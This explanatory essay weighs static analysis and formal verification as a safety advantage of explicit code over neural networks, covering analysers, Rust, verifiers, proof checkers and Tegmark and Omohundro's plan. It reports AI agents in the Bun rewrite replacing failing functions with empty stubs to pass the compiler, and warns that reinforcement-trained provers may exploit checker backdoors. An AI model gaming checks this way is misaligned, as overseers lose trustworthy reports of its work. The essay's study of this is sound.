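# Static analysis and formal verification as the safety advantage of explicit code over neural network weights

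## What is the claim, and how does analysing code differ from reading it?

Static analysis derives facts about a program's behaviour without running it. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Engineers have long used both on software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft flight controls. Some AI safety researchers now want to use them on AI systems too. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and these researchers hope that explicit code could one day do the same work more safely. The usual argument for explicit code is that people can read it. Another is that software tools can prove things about code whether or not anyone reads it, and can prove much less about neural networks.

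### One function, stored two ways

Take the job of returning the larger of two numbers, a and b. As explicit code it needs one rule:

```
if a > b: return a
else:     return b
```

A neural network does the job with arithmetic alone. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results, replaces any negative total with zero and passes what remains to the next layer. Write relu(x) for the step that leaves a positive x alone and turns a negative x into zero. Then this small network gives the same answer as the code:

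max(a, b) = relu(a − b) + relu(b) − relu(−b)

With a = 3 and b = 5, the three terms are 0, 5 and 0, and the total is 5. With a = 3 and b = −2, they are 5, 0 and 2, and the total is 5 + 0 − 2 = 3. Everything specific to the task is in nine numbers, the network's weights. Six lead into the three relu steps and three lead out. The short program that multiplies and adds stays the same whatever the network computes. Training would find the weights by adjusting them until the outputs matched a set of examples, and would probably produce values less tidy than 1, 0 and −1.

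A person could write the two lines of code above, but the safety argument concerns synthesized programs, which a machine search or a language model produces.

### Testing samples the inputs, and proof covers them

Showing that a program is correct requires a specification, which defines in a formal language what "correct" means. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, the specification has three clauses: the result is at least a, it is at least b, and it equals one of them. Without the last clause, a program that always returned the largest number the machine can hold would pass.

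Testing means running the program on some inputs and comparing the results with the specification. If a and b are 32-bit integers, there are 2^64 possible pairs, and checking them all at a billion pairs a second would take 584 years, so practical tests cover only a small sample. A proof needs only two cases. If a > b, the program returns a, which is at least a, greater than b and one of the two inputs. Otherwise it returns b, which is at least a, at least b and one of the two inputs. This covers all 2^64 pairs because the argument uses only the comparison, not the particular values.

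For longer programs, people want a tool to find such arguments, but theory shows that no tool can answer every question about every program. Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* explains the standard way round this limit with a picture in which every possible run of the program is a curve and the erroneous states form a forbidden zone. Testing follows some of the curves. A static analyser computes an over-approximation, a region that contains every possible curve and perhaps some impossible ones. If the whole region lies outside the forbidden zone, no real run can reach an erroneous state.

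An analyser that works this way is sound, which means it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. But it can warn of an error that cannot happen (a false alarm), because the region may overlap the forbidden zone even when no real run enters that zone.

### A short program that people misread

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle of the range, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. The line that finds the middle usually looks like this:

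```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

Almost any programmer reads the line `int mid = (low + high) / 2;` in a binary search as "take the average". *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) explains that the line fails when the sum exceeds the largest value an `int` can hold. Jon Bentley had proved the version in his textbook *Programming Pearls* correct and then tested it, but the bug went unnoticed for two decades. Joshua Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

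A 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the list has 1.4 billion entries and the item is near the top. On the third step, the program adds roughly 1.05 billion and 1.4 billion. The sum is too big and wraps round to a negative number, so the program looks for an entry at a negative position. This stops a Java program with an error and has unpredictable results in C. Tests had missed the bug because it only appears with lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s.

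Even a very crude analyser, one that records only the smallest and largest value each variable can take, would catch it. Inside the loop, low and high can each be anything from 0 to 2,147,483,646, so their sum can reach 4,294,967,292. That is over the limit, so the tool raises an alarm. It does this without any information about what searching is. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* lists both this kind of overflow and indexing outside an array among the errors covered by Astrée, an analyser for C programs.

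Bloch's repair also shows how a false alarm arises. The corrected line, low + (high − low) / 2, is safe because low never exceeds high inside the loop, so the midpoint cannot exceed high. But the crude analyser does not track how low and high relate. It allows for a run in which low is at its maximum and the gap between low and high is also enormous, so it raises an alarm about a case that cannot occur. An analyser that also tracks the fact low ≤ high can rule this case out, but it needs more computation. The extra computation is often worthwhile. According to École Normale Supérieure, a false-alarm rate of 1% leaves 1,000 warnings in a program with 100,000 operations.

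Bloch concludes that proving a program correct is not enough and that people must also test it. That is a fair warning about proofs in general, but a person wrote this proof and treated the line as computing a true average. A proof about 32-bit integers would have failed at that line.

Programmers misread other code besides binary search. Researchers call tiny code patterns "atoms of confusion" when they mislead programmers despite being "unambiguous for the computer to execute" (*Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, 2024). One example is an "else" whose indentation suggests that it belongs to the wrong "if". In *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021), Langhout and Aniche gave 132 computer science students short snippets with and without such patterns. For 7 of the 14 patterns, the students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely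 to make a mistake. These students were novices, so the figures probably overstate the problem for professionals, but Bentley and Bloch were experienced programmers and still missed the binary search bug.

Having a language model read the code does not obviously help. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose in the same places as human readers' brain responses. Like a human reader, a model also checks only the inputs it considers.

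### A long program that nobody needs to read

In November 2003 the static analyser Astrée checked the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines of C, or more than 2,600 pages at fifty lines a page. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time and needed no human help. It proved that no run of the program could divide by zero, overflow or cause any other error on the tool's list, and no engineer had to understand the whole program to obtain that proof. École Normale Supérieure reports that the analysis raised no false alarms. The proof does not show that the aircraft flies well, and the program belonged to a restricted class that suits the tool.

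In a much larger example from mathematics, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that the company's model Claude had helped to find. The proof is some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is too much for any human to digest, so a small piece of software called the kernel checks it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. The example shows that people can be confident a proof is correct even when no one understands it. But because it is a proof and not an application program, it is little evidence of how well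 tools cope with ordinary software.

Readability is how well a person can understand a program by reading it, while analysability is how well software tools can establish the program's properties, whether or not a person understands it. Readers got the binary search wrong even though it is readable. A tool analysed the Airbus program within a few hours, although the program is too long for any one person to read.

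### Where the claim comes from

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro give the fullest statement of a safety plan built on analysability in *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). In a talk a few months earlier, *Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro (2023) had called existing alignment methods important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees. *Provably Safe Systems* proposes that the powerful AI systems people deploy should generally not be neural networks. Networks would do the learning, and AI would then turn what they had learned into ordinary code with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only code with such a proof.

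Tegmark and Omohundro argue for separating learning from running. Networks learn well because their outputs change smoothly as the weights change, so a training procedure can always calculate which small adjustment would help. Programs don't change smoothly in this way, and searching through all possible programs is hopeless by comparison. After training, though, the smoothness is no longer needed, and the network is just one of many ways to carry out the computation. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that verified code could replace it with no loss of performance. This assumes that the network contains a reasonably compact algorithm. In *Provably Safe AI*, another talk that year, Tegmark (2023) suggested that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts, and that a small part encodes the algorithms, which are what is worth proving things about.

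The two authors see two routes from network to code. A language model could write the code directly, much as a scientist writes down a method that began as a hunch. Or a second AI with full access to the network's weights could work out what it does and rewrite it as a program. In a talk, Tegmark described a toy case of the second route, in which an automated procedure turned a network that had learned binary addition into Python code, which his group then proved correct for all numbers.

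Tegmark and Omohundro argue for requiring proof because a computer has finitely many states. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a clever enough adversary may find that way. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the proof could be astronomically long, and it is useful only if someone can find it.

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that it is unrealistic to expect people to follow proofs about such complicated systems. Under their plan, people need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, a program that can be as short as a few hundred lines.

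In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) gave the name vericoding to having an AI write both a program and the proof that it meets a human's specification. He also conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the fraction of its knowledge that can be extracted. He observed that cats cannot code at all, while people can put a modest fraction of what they know into Python. On this view, a superintelligent system would be very good at exporting its knowledge into provably safe code.

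If that is right, the plan gets easier as the danger grows, but the evidence is thin. A comparison of two species does not establish a trend, and people still cannot write down how they recognise a face. The 2023 paper also raises a timing problem. A system may need to be about as intelligent as a human before it can turn its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that will be too late. The second route, in which a separate AI studies the weights, partly addresses this problem.

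### The common view that readability is the point

Most researchers who have tried to replace networks with programs give interpretability, rather than verification, as their main reason. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed learning policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions, in a "human-readable language", and listed formal verification last among the benefits. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) called verifiability "another important benefit", after interpretability. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) still credited programmatic policies with improving interpretability.

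Tegmark and Omohundro's plan doesn't depend on anyone being able to read the code, but commentators, too, have focused on readability. Mayer's *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (2023) describes the extracted program as "more human-comprehensible", and Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023) describes it as "more transparent than neural nets". This reading is understandable because Tegmark and Omohundro often complain that networks are inscrutable.

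A reader can notice a fault that nobody thought to forbid, whereas a verification tool checks only the properties it is given. A reader can also repair the code. In the 2021 work on synthesized policies, people had half an hour per program to understand the code and improve it by changing up to five statements. That is realistic for a program of a dozen lines, but it is hard to see how it could work for a program as capable as a general AI system. The safety case therefore needs something that does not depend on readers.

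### The claim in five premises

The argument for analysability as the safety advantage of code needs all of the following:

1. Tools can establish properties of code for every input.
2. The tools do not need a person who understands the code.
3. The tools for neural networks reach much less, in the size of the system and in the strength of the property.
4. Code that a machine synthesized for a general AI system would stay within the tools' reach.
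5. The properties that tools can prove bear on safety.

The Airbus analysis is good evidence for the first two, at least where the property is the absence of errors such as overflow.

Tegmark and Omohundro judge that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification, but they give no measurements. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) provides firmer evidence, though on a much smaller scale. It reports that the best network verifiers of the time, tools that try to prove properties of trained networks, were ineffective on a neural controller that had to stay safe indefinitely. The researchers instead synthesized a simpler program, verified it, and ran it alongside the network.

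The most speculative premise is that synthesized code will stay simple enough for analysis tools to handle. Tegmark's conjecture does not settle this, because it concerns how much knowledge can be extracted from a network and leaves open what the resulting code would be like. All of a system's knowledge might be exported as ten million lines of code on which every analyser produces too many false alarms to be useful. Code would then have an advantage only in components that stay small or regular enough for the tools.

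Tegmark and Omohundro want to require, for example, that an AI "never lies, never escapes", but their examples of properties that people could specify now are more modest, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Mayer doubts that anyone knows how to write down the more ambitious requirements. A proof that a program never overflows is useful for aircraft software, but an AI system that never overflows could still lie.

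## What can automatic tools establish about code?

Most automatic checking of code relies on type checking, abstract interpretation or model checking. A type checker compares each line with fixed rules. Abstract interpretation computes a region that contains every possible run, as in Cousot's picture. A model checker works through the states a program can reach. Each method can give a guarantee that covers every input, but they scale very differently, and each can fail on a correct program.

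### Type checking and Rust's ownership rules

A type is a label for the kind of value an expression can have, such as an integer or a piece of text. A type checker works outwards from the smallest parts of an expression. For example, if `name` is text, and `length` takes text and returns an integer, then `length(name) + 1` adds two integers and is itself an integer. If `name` were a date, the checker would reject the program before anyone ran it. To check a function call, it needs only the function's declared types, not its code. The work therefore grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, and compilers routinely type-check millions of lines.

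In exchange, the checker rejects some harmless programs. In a typed language, it will usually reject code that adds a number to a date, even in a branch that can never run, because it does not determine which branches run.

Ordinary type checking also misses many errors. A C compiler, for example, accepts a program that frees a block of memory and then reads from it. By then the block may hold other data, such as another user's password. Programmers call this error a use-after-free, and attackers have exploited it for decades.

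The language Rust extends type checking to cover such errors. Every value has one owner, usually a variable. The compiler inserts code that frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Assigning the value to another variable or passing it to a function moves the ownership, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old name. Code can also borrow a value through a reference, a pointer that the compiler tracks. A reference may not outlive the owner. While one part of the program holds a reference that can change the value, no other part may use a reference to it.

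Here is a program that breaks the borrowing rule:

```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line creates a list, and the second borrows its first element. The third line borrows the list again to change it, but the fourth still uses `first`, so the two borrows overlap and the compiler rejects the program. If the list had no room for a fourth element, `push` would copy it to a new block of memory and free the old one, leaving `first` pointing at freed memory. The equivalent C++ compiles without an error.

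Some errors depend on values that the compiler cannot predict, such as a list position that a user types in. Rust handles these by adding a check that stops the running program if the position is out of range.

Rust's rules are too strict for some necessary jobs, such as calling a library written in C. For these, a programmer can mark a block of code `unsafe`. Inside the block, the program may follow a raw pointer, an address whose owner and lifetime the compiler does not track, and the programmer is responsible for keeping to the memory rules. Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs, checks for errors such as out-of-bounds access, use-after-free and reads of uninitialised data. Errors in an `unsafe` block can also affect safe code. *RustGo* (2026) points out that a reference in safe code may lead to memory already freed through a raw pointer.

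The guarantee for the safe part of a Rust program holds only if no unsafe block causes undefined behavior. Running the program cannot prove this. According to its documentation, Miri can detect undefined behavior in particular runs but can never show that a piece of code is free of it.

A program written in Rust can therefore contain almost any share of unsafe code. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) reports that raw machine translations of 12 C projects declared 99.8% of their functions unsafe. *AdaTrans* (2026) describes a translator based on a language model that placed less than 0.1% of its lines in unsafe blocks on a set of 104 problems, compared with 97.94% for another translator. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) reports translations of eight C projects with no unsafe code. Anyone assessing a synthesized Rust program should first ask how much of it is unsafe.

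### Abstract interpretation on one loop

Type rules are the same for every program. Abstract interpretation instead works out facts about the particular program in front of it. Consider this loop:

```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 2
```

A person can see that x ends at exactly 100. Suppose an analyser records only an interval for x, from smallest to largest, like the crude one that caught the binary search bug. It follows the program with intervals in place of numbers:

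1. Before the loop, x lies in [0, 0].
2. One pass adds 2, which gives [2, 2]. The analyser merges this with the starting interval, so at the loop test x lies in [0, 2].
3. Further passes give [0, 4], [0, 6] and so on up to [0, 100].
4. Only values below 100 enter the loop again. The interval [0, 100] cut off below 100 is [0, 99], and adding 2 gives [2, 101]. Merged with the start, this is [0, 101].
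5. Another pass gives [0, 101] again. Nothing changes any more, so the analyser stops.

The result, 0 ≤ x ≤ 101, is an invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the loop test. The program leaves the loop only when x is at least 100, so the analyser reports 100 ≤ x ≤ 101 at the exit.

The spurious 101 enters at step 4. An interval cannot leave out odd numbers, so [0, 99] includes 99, a value that x never takes, and 99 + 2 is 101. The resulting interval is an over-approximation because it contains 101 as well as the one value that can occur.

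If the next line of the program divides by 101 − x, the analyser raises a false alarm, because its approximation allows x to be 101, which would make the divisor zero, although x never takes that value when the program runs. If the line divided by 100 − x instead, the alarm would be correct, because x can be 100, and a sound analyser is guaranteed to raise it.

The analyser can eliminate the false alarm by also recording whether x is even or odd. Zero is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so x is even at every loop test. At step 4, the analyser can now tighten [0, 99] to [0, 98], because 99 is odd. Adding 2 gives [2, 100], the invariant settles at [0, 100], and the only possible value of x at the exit is 100.

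Specialists call the kind of fact that an analyser records its abstract domain. Richer domains take more computing time and memory. Recording an interval and a parity for each of 1,000 variables takes 2,000 entries, but recording a relation between each pair of variables, such as the low ≤ high that the binary search needed, takes 499,500. Analysers that scale to large programs use the richer domains selectively.

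The walk above took about 50 passes, and a loop that ran to a billion would take half a billion. Real analysers use a shortcut called widening. When a bound keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity and then checks what follows. With x in [0, ∞), only [0, 99] enters the loop, one pass gives [2, 101], and the analyser reaches [0, 101] in a few steps. The number of steps no longer depends on the loop's limit, which is how abstract interpretation can cover billions of runs in minutes. Widening can also lose precision. If the later step fails to bring an infinite bound back down, that bound will cause false alarms throughout the rest of the program.

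### Model checking and the number of states

A model checker can be exact where interval analysis only approximates. A program's state is the value of every variable plus the point that execution has reached. The checker starts from the initial state, computes every possible next state, and repeats this for each new state. If it reaches a forbidden state, it can print the full path to it, which shows an engineer how to reproduce the error. If it runs out of new states without reaching a forbidden one, the program cannot fail in that way.

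This works on the loop above. At the loop test, x takes the values 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100, giving 51 states, and the checker finds that x is 100 at the exit.

The difficulty is that the number of possible states multiplies with each added variable. Ten 32-bit variables have 2^320 combinations of values, or about 10^96, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, are another source of growth. The steps of two ten-step threads can interleave in 184,756 orders, and those of three in about 5.6 trillion.

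A checker can avoid listing the states one by one by describing a huge set of them with a single formula. The formula "x is even and below 100" covers 50 non-negative values, and a similar one could cover billions. Bounded model checking follows the program for a fixed number of loop passes, turns those passes into one large formula, and uses a program called a solver to search for values that make it true. Any values the solver finds describe a real failing run. But the guarantee covers only runs within the fixed number of passes. With a limit of ten, the checker would follow our loop only as far as x = 20 and would never reach the division.

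Another method starts from a rough description of the program and refines it. To show that x is never 101 at the exit, the checker might at first track only whether x is below 100, which leaves 101 possible. The checker then tests the path that leads to 101 against the real program, finds that no run can follow it, and derives a fact that excludes it, such as "x is even". It adds this fact to the description and checks again. This automates what the designer of an abstract interpreter did by hand when adding parity, but the refinement is not guaranteed to end.

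### Rice's theorem and programs designed for proof

Better engineering cannot remove all of these failures. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

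No tool can decide, for every program, whether it ever returns 0. Suppose one could. For any program P, we can build a program Q that runs P, discards the result and returns 0. Q returns 0 exactly when P finishes, so the tool could also decide whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every program.

The theorem applies to any algorithm, so it limits AI systems too, however intelligent they are. It rules out an automatic tool that accepts every program and always answers correctly. It does not rule out a tool that sometimes answers "unknown", and it does not show that any particular program is impossible to verify. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, whereas real computers have a finite number of states. This difference helps little in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

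People often raise this limit as an objection to plans like Tegmark and Omohundro's. Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design a system from the start so that its safety can be proved. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, adds that most real code is simple enough for ordinary proof techniques. A program that crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers is false would be bad code, and reviewers would reject it.

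The reply works against the theorem. If a secure machine refuses to run any program without a proof, an undecided case may mean losing a useful program, but it does no harm. However, this approach excludes most existing software, and Omohundro accepts that older systems will stay vulnerable during a hard transition. It also moves the burden from the tool to the author of the code. A synthesizer has to find a program that does the job and that a tool can also handle, and fewer programs meet both conditions. Dougherty's claim is more limited. It mainly concerns pure functions, which compute an output from an input and touch nothing else, and he regards specifications for code that acts on the outside world as a distant prospect.

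How much useful code falls within the tools' reach is an empirical matter, and a large competition measures part of it every year.

### How far the tools reached in 2026

SV-COMP is an annual competition for automatic software verifiers. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that the 2026 edition ran 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. Each task pairs a program with one of six properties:

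- execution never reaches a given function (unreachability);
- the program uses memory safely, with only valid accesses and releases;
- it frees all of its memory before it ends (memory cleanup);
- signed integers never overflow;
- no data race occurs, meaning that two threads never touch the same data at the same time without coordination while one of them changes it;
- the program always terminates.

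Any condition that code can test can be stated as an unreachability problem for a tool to verify. For example, an engineer can write "if the balance is negative, call `error`" and ask for a proof that execution never reaches `error`.

A verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task, and no human help. It earned 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for finding a real violation. It lost 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so one wrong proof cancelled 16 correct ones. In many categories it also had to supply evidence for its answer that a second tool could confirm.

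These are the results of the winner in each group of C tasks, as Beyer and Strejček give them:

| Group of tasks | Tasks | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 (80%) | 1 | 3 |
| Overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
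| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

The last group, software systems, draws on real software, including Linux device drivers, the BusyBox and coreutils command-line tools, and an Intel security module. The other groups rely much more on small programs that test one difficulty at a time. CPAchecker solved 62% of the tasks outside the software systems group and 42% inside it, while Symbiotic solved 47% and 27%. Program size and complexity may not explain the whole drop, because the mix of properties also differs between the groups, but that difference alone is unlikely to account for a fall of about 20 percentage points for both tools.

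Wrong answers were rare. Across all the C tasks, CPAchecker solved 21,632 and gave four false alarms and no wrong proofs. UAutomizer, which won overall because the scoring balances the groups, solved 16,550 and gave seven false alarms and three wrong proofs. A sound tool should give no wrong proofs, but tools contain bugs, and Beyer and Strejček complain that C and Java lack a clear formal definition of what programs in them mean. The error rates are probably lower than they would be on unfamiliar code, because the tasks are public and teams can spend weeks running their verifiers on them and fixing mistakes before the final evaluation.

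The results also show that more exact analysis takes more processor time. Counting only proofs of correctness, UAutomizer, which refines its description of a program step by step, solved 11,686 tasks in about 200 hours of processor time. Goblint, which relies on abstract interpretation, solved 10,364 in 24 hours, with no wrong proofs.

Astrée, which also relies on abstract interpretation, raised no false alarms on the 132,000 lines of Airbus code, while the best tools of 2026 solved fewer than half of the tasks from real software systems. The difference is probably due to the style of the code. Flight control programs of this kind repeat one fixed cycle, never request memory while they run and do not use recursion, and Astrée's developers added abstract domains for the arithmetic in such programs. A device driver, by contrast, follows chains of pointers through memory that is requested and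 released as the program runs. This is good evidence for Omohundro's reply, because it suggests that a program's design can matter more than its length. However, synthesized code will resemble flight control software only if someone makes sure that it does.

### Half a million lines, rewritten by a machine

Type checking is less demanding than these verifiers, and it has already been used on machine-written code on a large scale. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Until 2026 its core consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated all of it into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it, so he has an interest in the rewrite looking successful, but he is specific about what went wrong.

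A steady stream of memory errors prompted the move. One, in a networking module, let user code grow a table while Bun still held pointers into the old copy. The `v.push(4)` program above has the same error, and code with this error does not compile in safe Rust.

Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once. After they drafted the code and split it into about 100 packages, the compiler reported roughly 16,000 errors, each with its line and the rule it broke. Type checking a function requires only the declared types of other functions, so the instances could fix the packages in parallel without anyone having to keep all 780,000 lines of Rust in mind.

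Some instances satisfied the compiler more quickly by replacing the functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that do nothing useful. A stub with the right types passes the type checker. Sumner had to tell the reviewing instances to reject such workarounds, and the test suite eventually established that the functions did their jobs.

The compiler does guarantee that code outside the unsafe blocks cannot free memory twice, use it after release or cause a data race, but only if the unsafe blocks and the foreign code follow the rules. In July 2026, about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines (under 4%) were inside unsafe blocks. The unsafe keyword was used about 13,000 times, however, so there are thousands of places where someone has to check that the code follows the rules because the compiler cannot. About a fifth of Bun is C++, which the Rust compiler does not check at all.

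Errors did get through there. In one case, the new code passed a Rust object to a C library that would close it a moment later. Rust freed the object as soon as its owner went out of scope, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, but a second instance of Claude, which saw only the changed lines and was told to assume they were wrong, found the mistake before the merge.

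Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* (2026) describes another error that survived the merge, in which a function for file paths could return a reference to memory the program had already freed. The function's unsafe block hid this from the compiler, so a caller could trigger the error without writing `unsafe`. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which doesn't remove the error but forces every caller to acknowledge the risk by writing `unsafe`.

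The compiler also did not check that the new program behaved like the old one. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a line of Zig both updated a table and checked the result. The Rust version looked almost the same, but Rust deletes that kind of check from the version it builds for users, so the update was deleted too. Every type was correct, so type checking did not catch the mistake. Another regression involved an old mistake that could write one place past the end of a list. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had left out bounds checks, but Rust keeps them, so the program now stopped with an error. That is safer than silently corrupting memory, but it is still a failure. Astrée's result for the Airbus software was stronger because it proved that no such error could happen.

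Bun therefore relied on tests to check behaviour, with more than a million individual checks on each main platform. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the developers of adjusting some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner said that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but this does not fully address whether tests were changed. Bun (2026) released the Rust version as stable version 1.4 in August.

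A more controlled experiment, in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026), suggests how much such tests can miss. AI agents translated six interpreters (programs that run other programs), each between 6,000 and 23,000 lines long. All six translations passed every test the agents could see, but only 62% to 92% of the separate tests the agents never saw.

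Translating a program into safe Rust can preserve the harm of a memory error in the original. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Star is Reborn*, studied an early version of the interpreter for PHP, the language behind most websites. Its core has 37,000 lines of C, and one of its bugs frees a value while the program still holds a pointer to it. A straightforward translation into safe Rust might keep PHP's values in a numbered list and use positions in place of pointers. The program would then still hold the position of the freed value. If the interpreter reuses that position for a database password, a visitor who asks for their own user name receives the password. Rust reports no error because every access is within bounds and every type is correct.

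Li and colleagues collected 173 past memory vulnerabilities that affect this version and found that at least 56 involve unintended access of this kind, which safe Rust alone does not prevent. Their own translation handles all 173 safely. To achieve this, they had to specify which values each PHP operation may read, change or share, and prove by machine that a core part of the interpreter follows those rules.

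## Does a machine-checked proof remove the need to read the code?

The analysers and model checkers described so far have to find their own arguments, and when they can't find one, they stop without an answer or raise false alarms. In deductive verification, a person or an AI model supplies the argument and a machine checks it. This makes it possible to prove much stronger properties, such as that a sorting function sorts its input. People can rely on the result without reading the program or the proof, but someone has to read the statement that the proof establishes.

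### Proving one loop correct

The loop from the previous section starts with x at 0 and keeps adding 2 while x is below 100. We want to prove that x is exactly 100 when the loop ends. This is a postcondition, a claim about what is true after code runs. A precondition is what must be true before the code runs, and this loop doesn't need one.

The proof rests on an invariant, here "x is even and between 0 and 100". It takes three checks:

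1. **Entry.** When execution first reaches the loop test, x is 0, which is even and between 0 and 100.
2. **Preservation.** Suppose the invariant is true and the loop runs once more. Then x is even and below 100, so it is at most 98. Adding 2 gives an even number between 2 and 100, so the invariant is still true.
3. **Exit.** The loop ends only when x is at least 100. By the invariant, x is at most 100. So x is 100.

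The argument would be just as short if the loop ran to a billion, because the preservation check covers every pass at once. The three checks show only that x is 100 if the loop ends. It does end, because 100 − x falls by 2 on every pass and, by the invariant, never drops below zero.

Finding an invariant is much harder than checking one. "x is at most 100" is also true every time execution reaches the loop test, but it fails the preservation check because, like the interval analysis, it allows x to be 99. Someone has to notice that evenness matters. In large programs, finding invariants is most of the work. The team that verified seL4, an operating system kernel, in 2009 proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated. In the largest stage of the proof, the invariants took about 80% of the effort.

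### Contracts, solvers and proof checkers

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, carries out the checks automatically once the invariant is written down:

```
method CountUp() returns (x: int)
  ensures x == 100
{
  x := 0;
  while x < 100
    invariant 0 <= x <= 100 && x % 2 == 0
  {
    x := x + 2;
  }
}
```

Dafny turns each check into a formula and passes it to a solver, the same kind of program that bounded model checkers use. To check preservation, the solver looks for an even x from 0 to 99 for which x + 2 is odd or above 100. No such number exists, so the check passes. Verus does the same for Rust programs.

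A function's precondition and postcondition form its contract. The contract for binary search might require a sorted list and guarantee that the function either returns the item's position or correctly reports that the item is missing. To verify the function, the tool assumes that the list is sorted and proves the guarantee. To verify code that calls the function, the tool proves that the list is sorted at that point and then assumes the guarantee, without examining the function's code. A programmer can therefore replace the search with a faster one, and every caller's proof stays valid as long as the new code meets the old contract. Type checkers use declared types in the same way, but a contract can express far more.

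Solvers are large programs with bugs, so anyone who relies on Dafny or Verus has to include the solver in the trusted base, the set of things a proof assumes to be correct. Interactive provers such as Lean have a smaller trusted base. The author of a Lean proof writes commands that break a goal into simpler goals, and Lean expands the commands into a complete proof in which every step applies a basic logical rule. Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, then checks each step and rejects the proof if the software that expanded the commands made a mistake. The kernel could have a bug too, but as Hindustan Times explains, people have written versions of it in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

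### Proofs from a source that nobody trusts

In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run code from strangers safely. The computer that will run the code (the consumer) publishes a safety policy, which might let a program read a network packet but forbid it to write outside a small scratch area. The program's supplier (the producer) attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. The consumer uses the code it received to work out which formula must be true for the program to be safe, then checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If it does, the program can run at full speed without further checks.

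The producer finds the invariants and arguments, which is the hard part, and the consumer only checks them. The consumer doesn't need to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the consumer will usually derive a different formula from it, and the old proof won't fit. If the proof still fits, the altered program also satisfies the policy.

Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware, which would run only code with a proof, applies the same idea on a larger scale. The producer could be a neural network that nobody understands. The checker would then need to be more robust than it would for a human producer, because a network trained to get proofs accepted may learn any trick that gets a false proof accepted. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Why Lean?*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is very good at finding such backdoors. De Moura,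 who created Lean, offers its small kernel and independent versions of that kernel as the defence.

### What a proof cost in 2009 and in 2026

For decades few people had the resources for this kind of proof. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that the seL4 proof came to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of C that it covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including designing the kernel and researching new tools, though the team thought it could repeat the job in under ten. The verification found 144 bugs.

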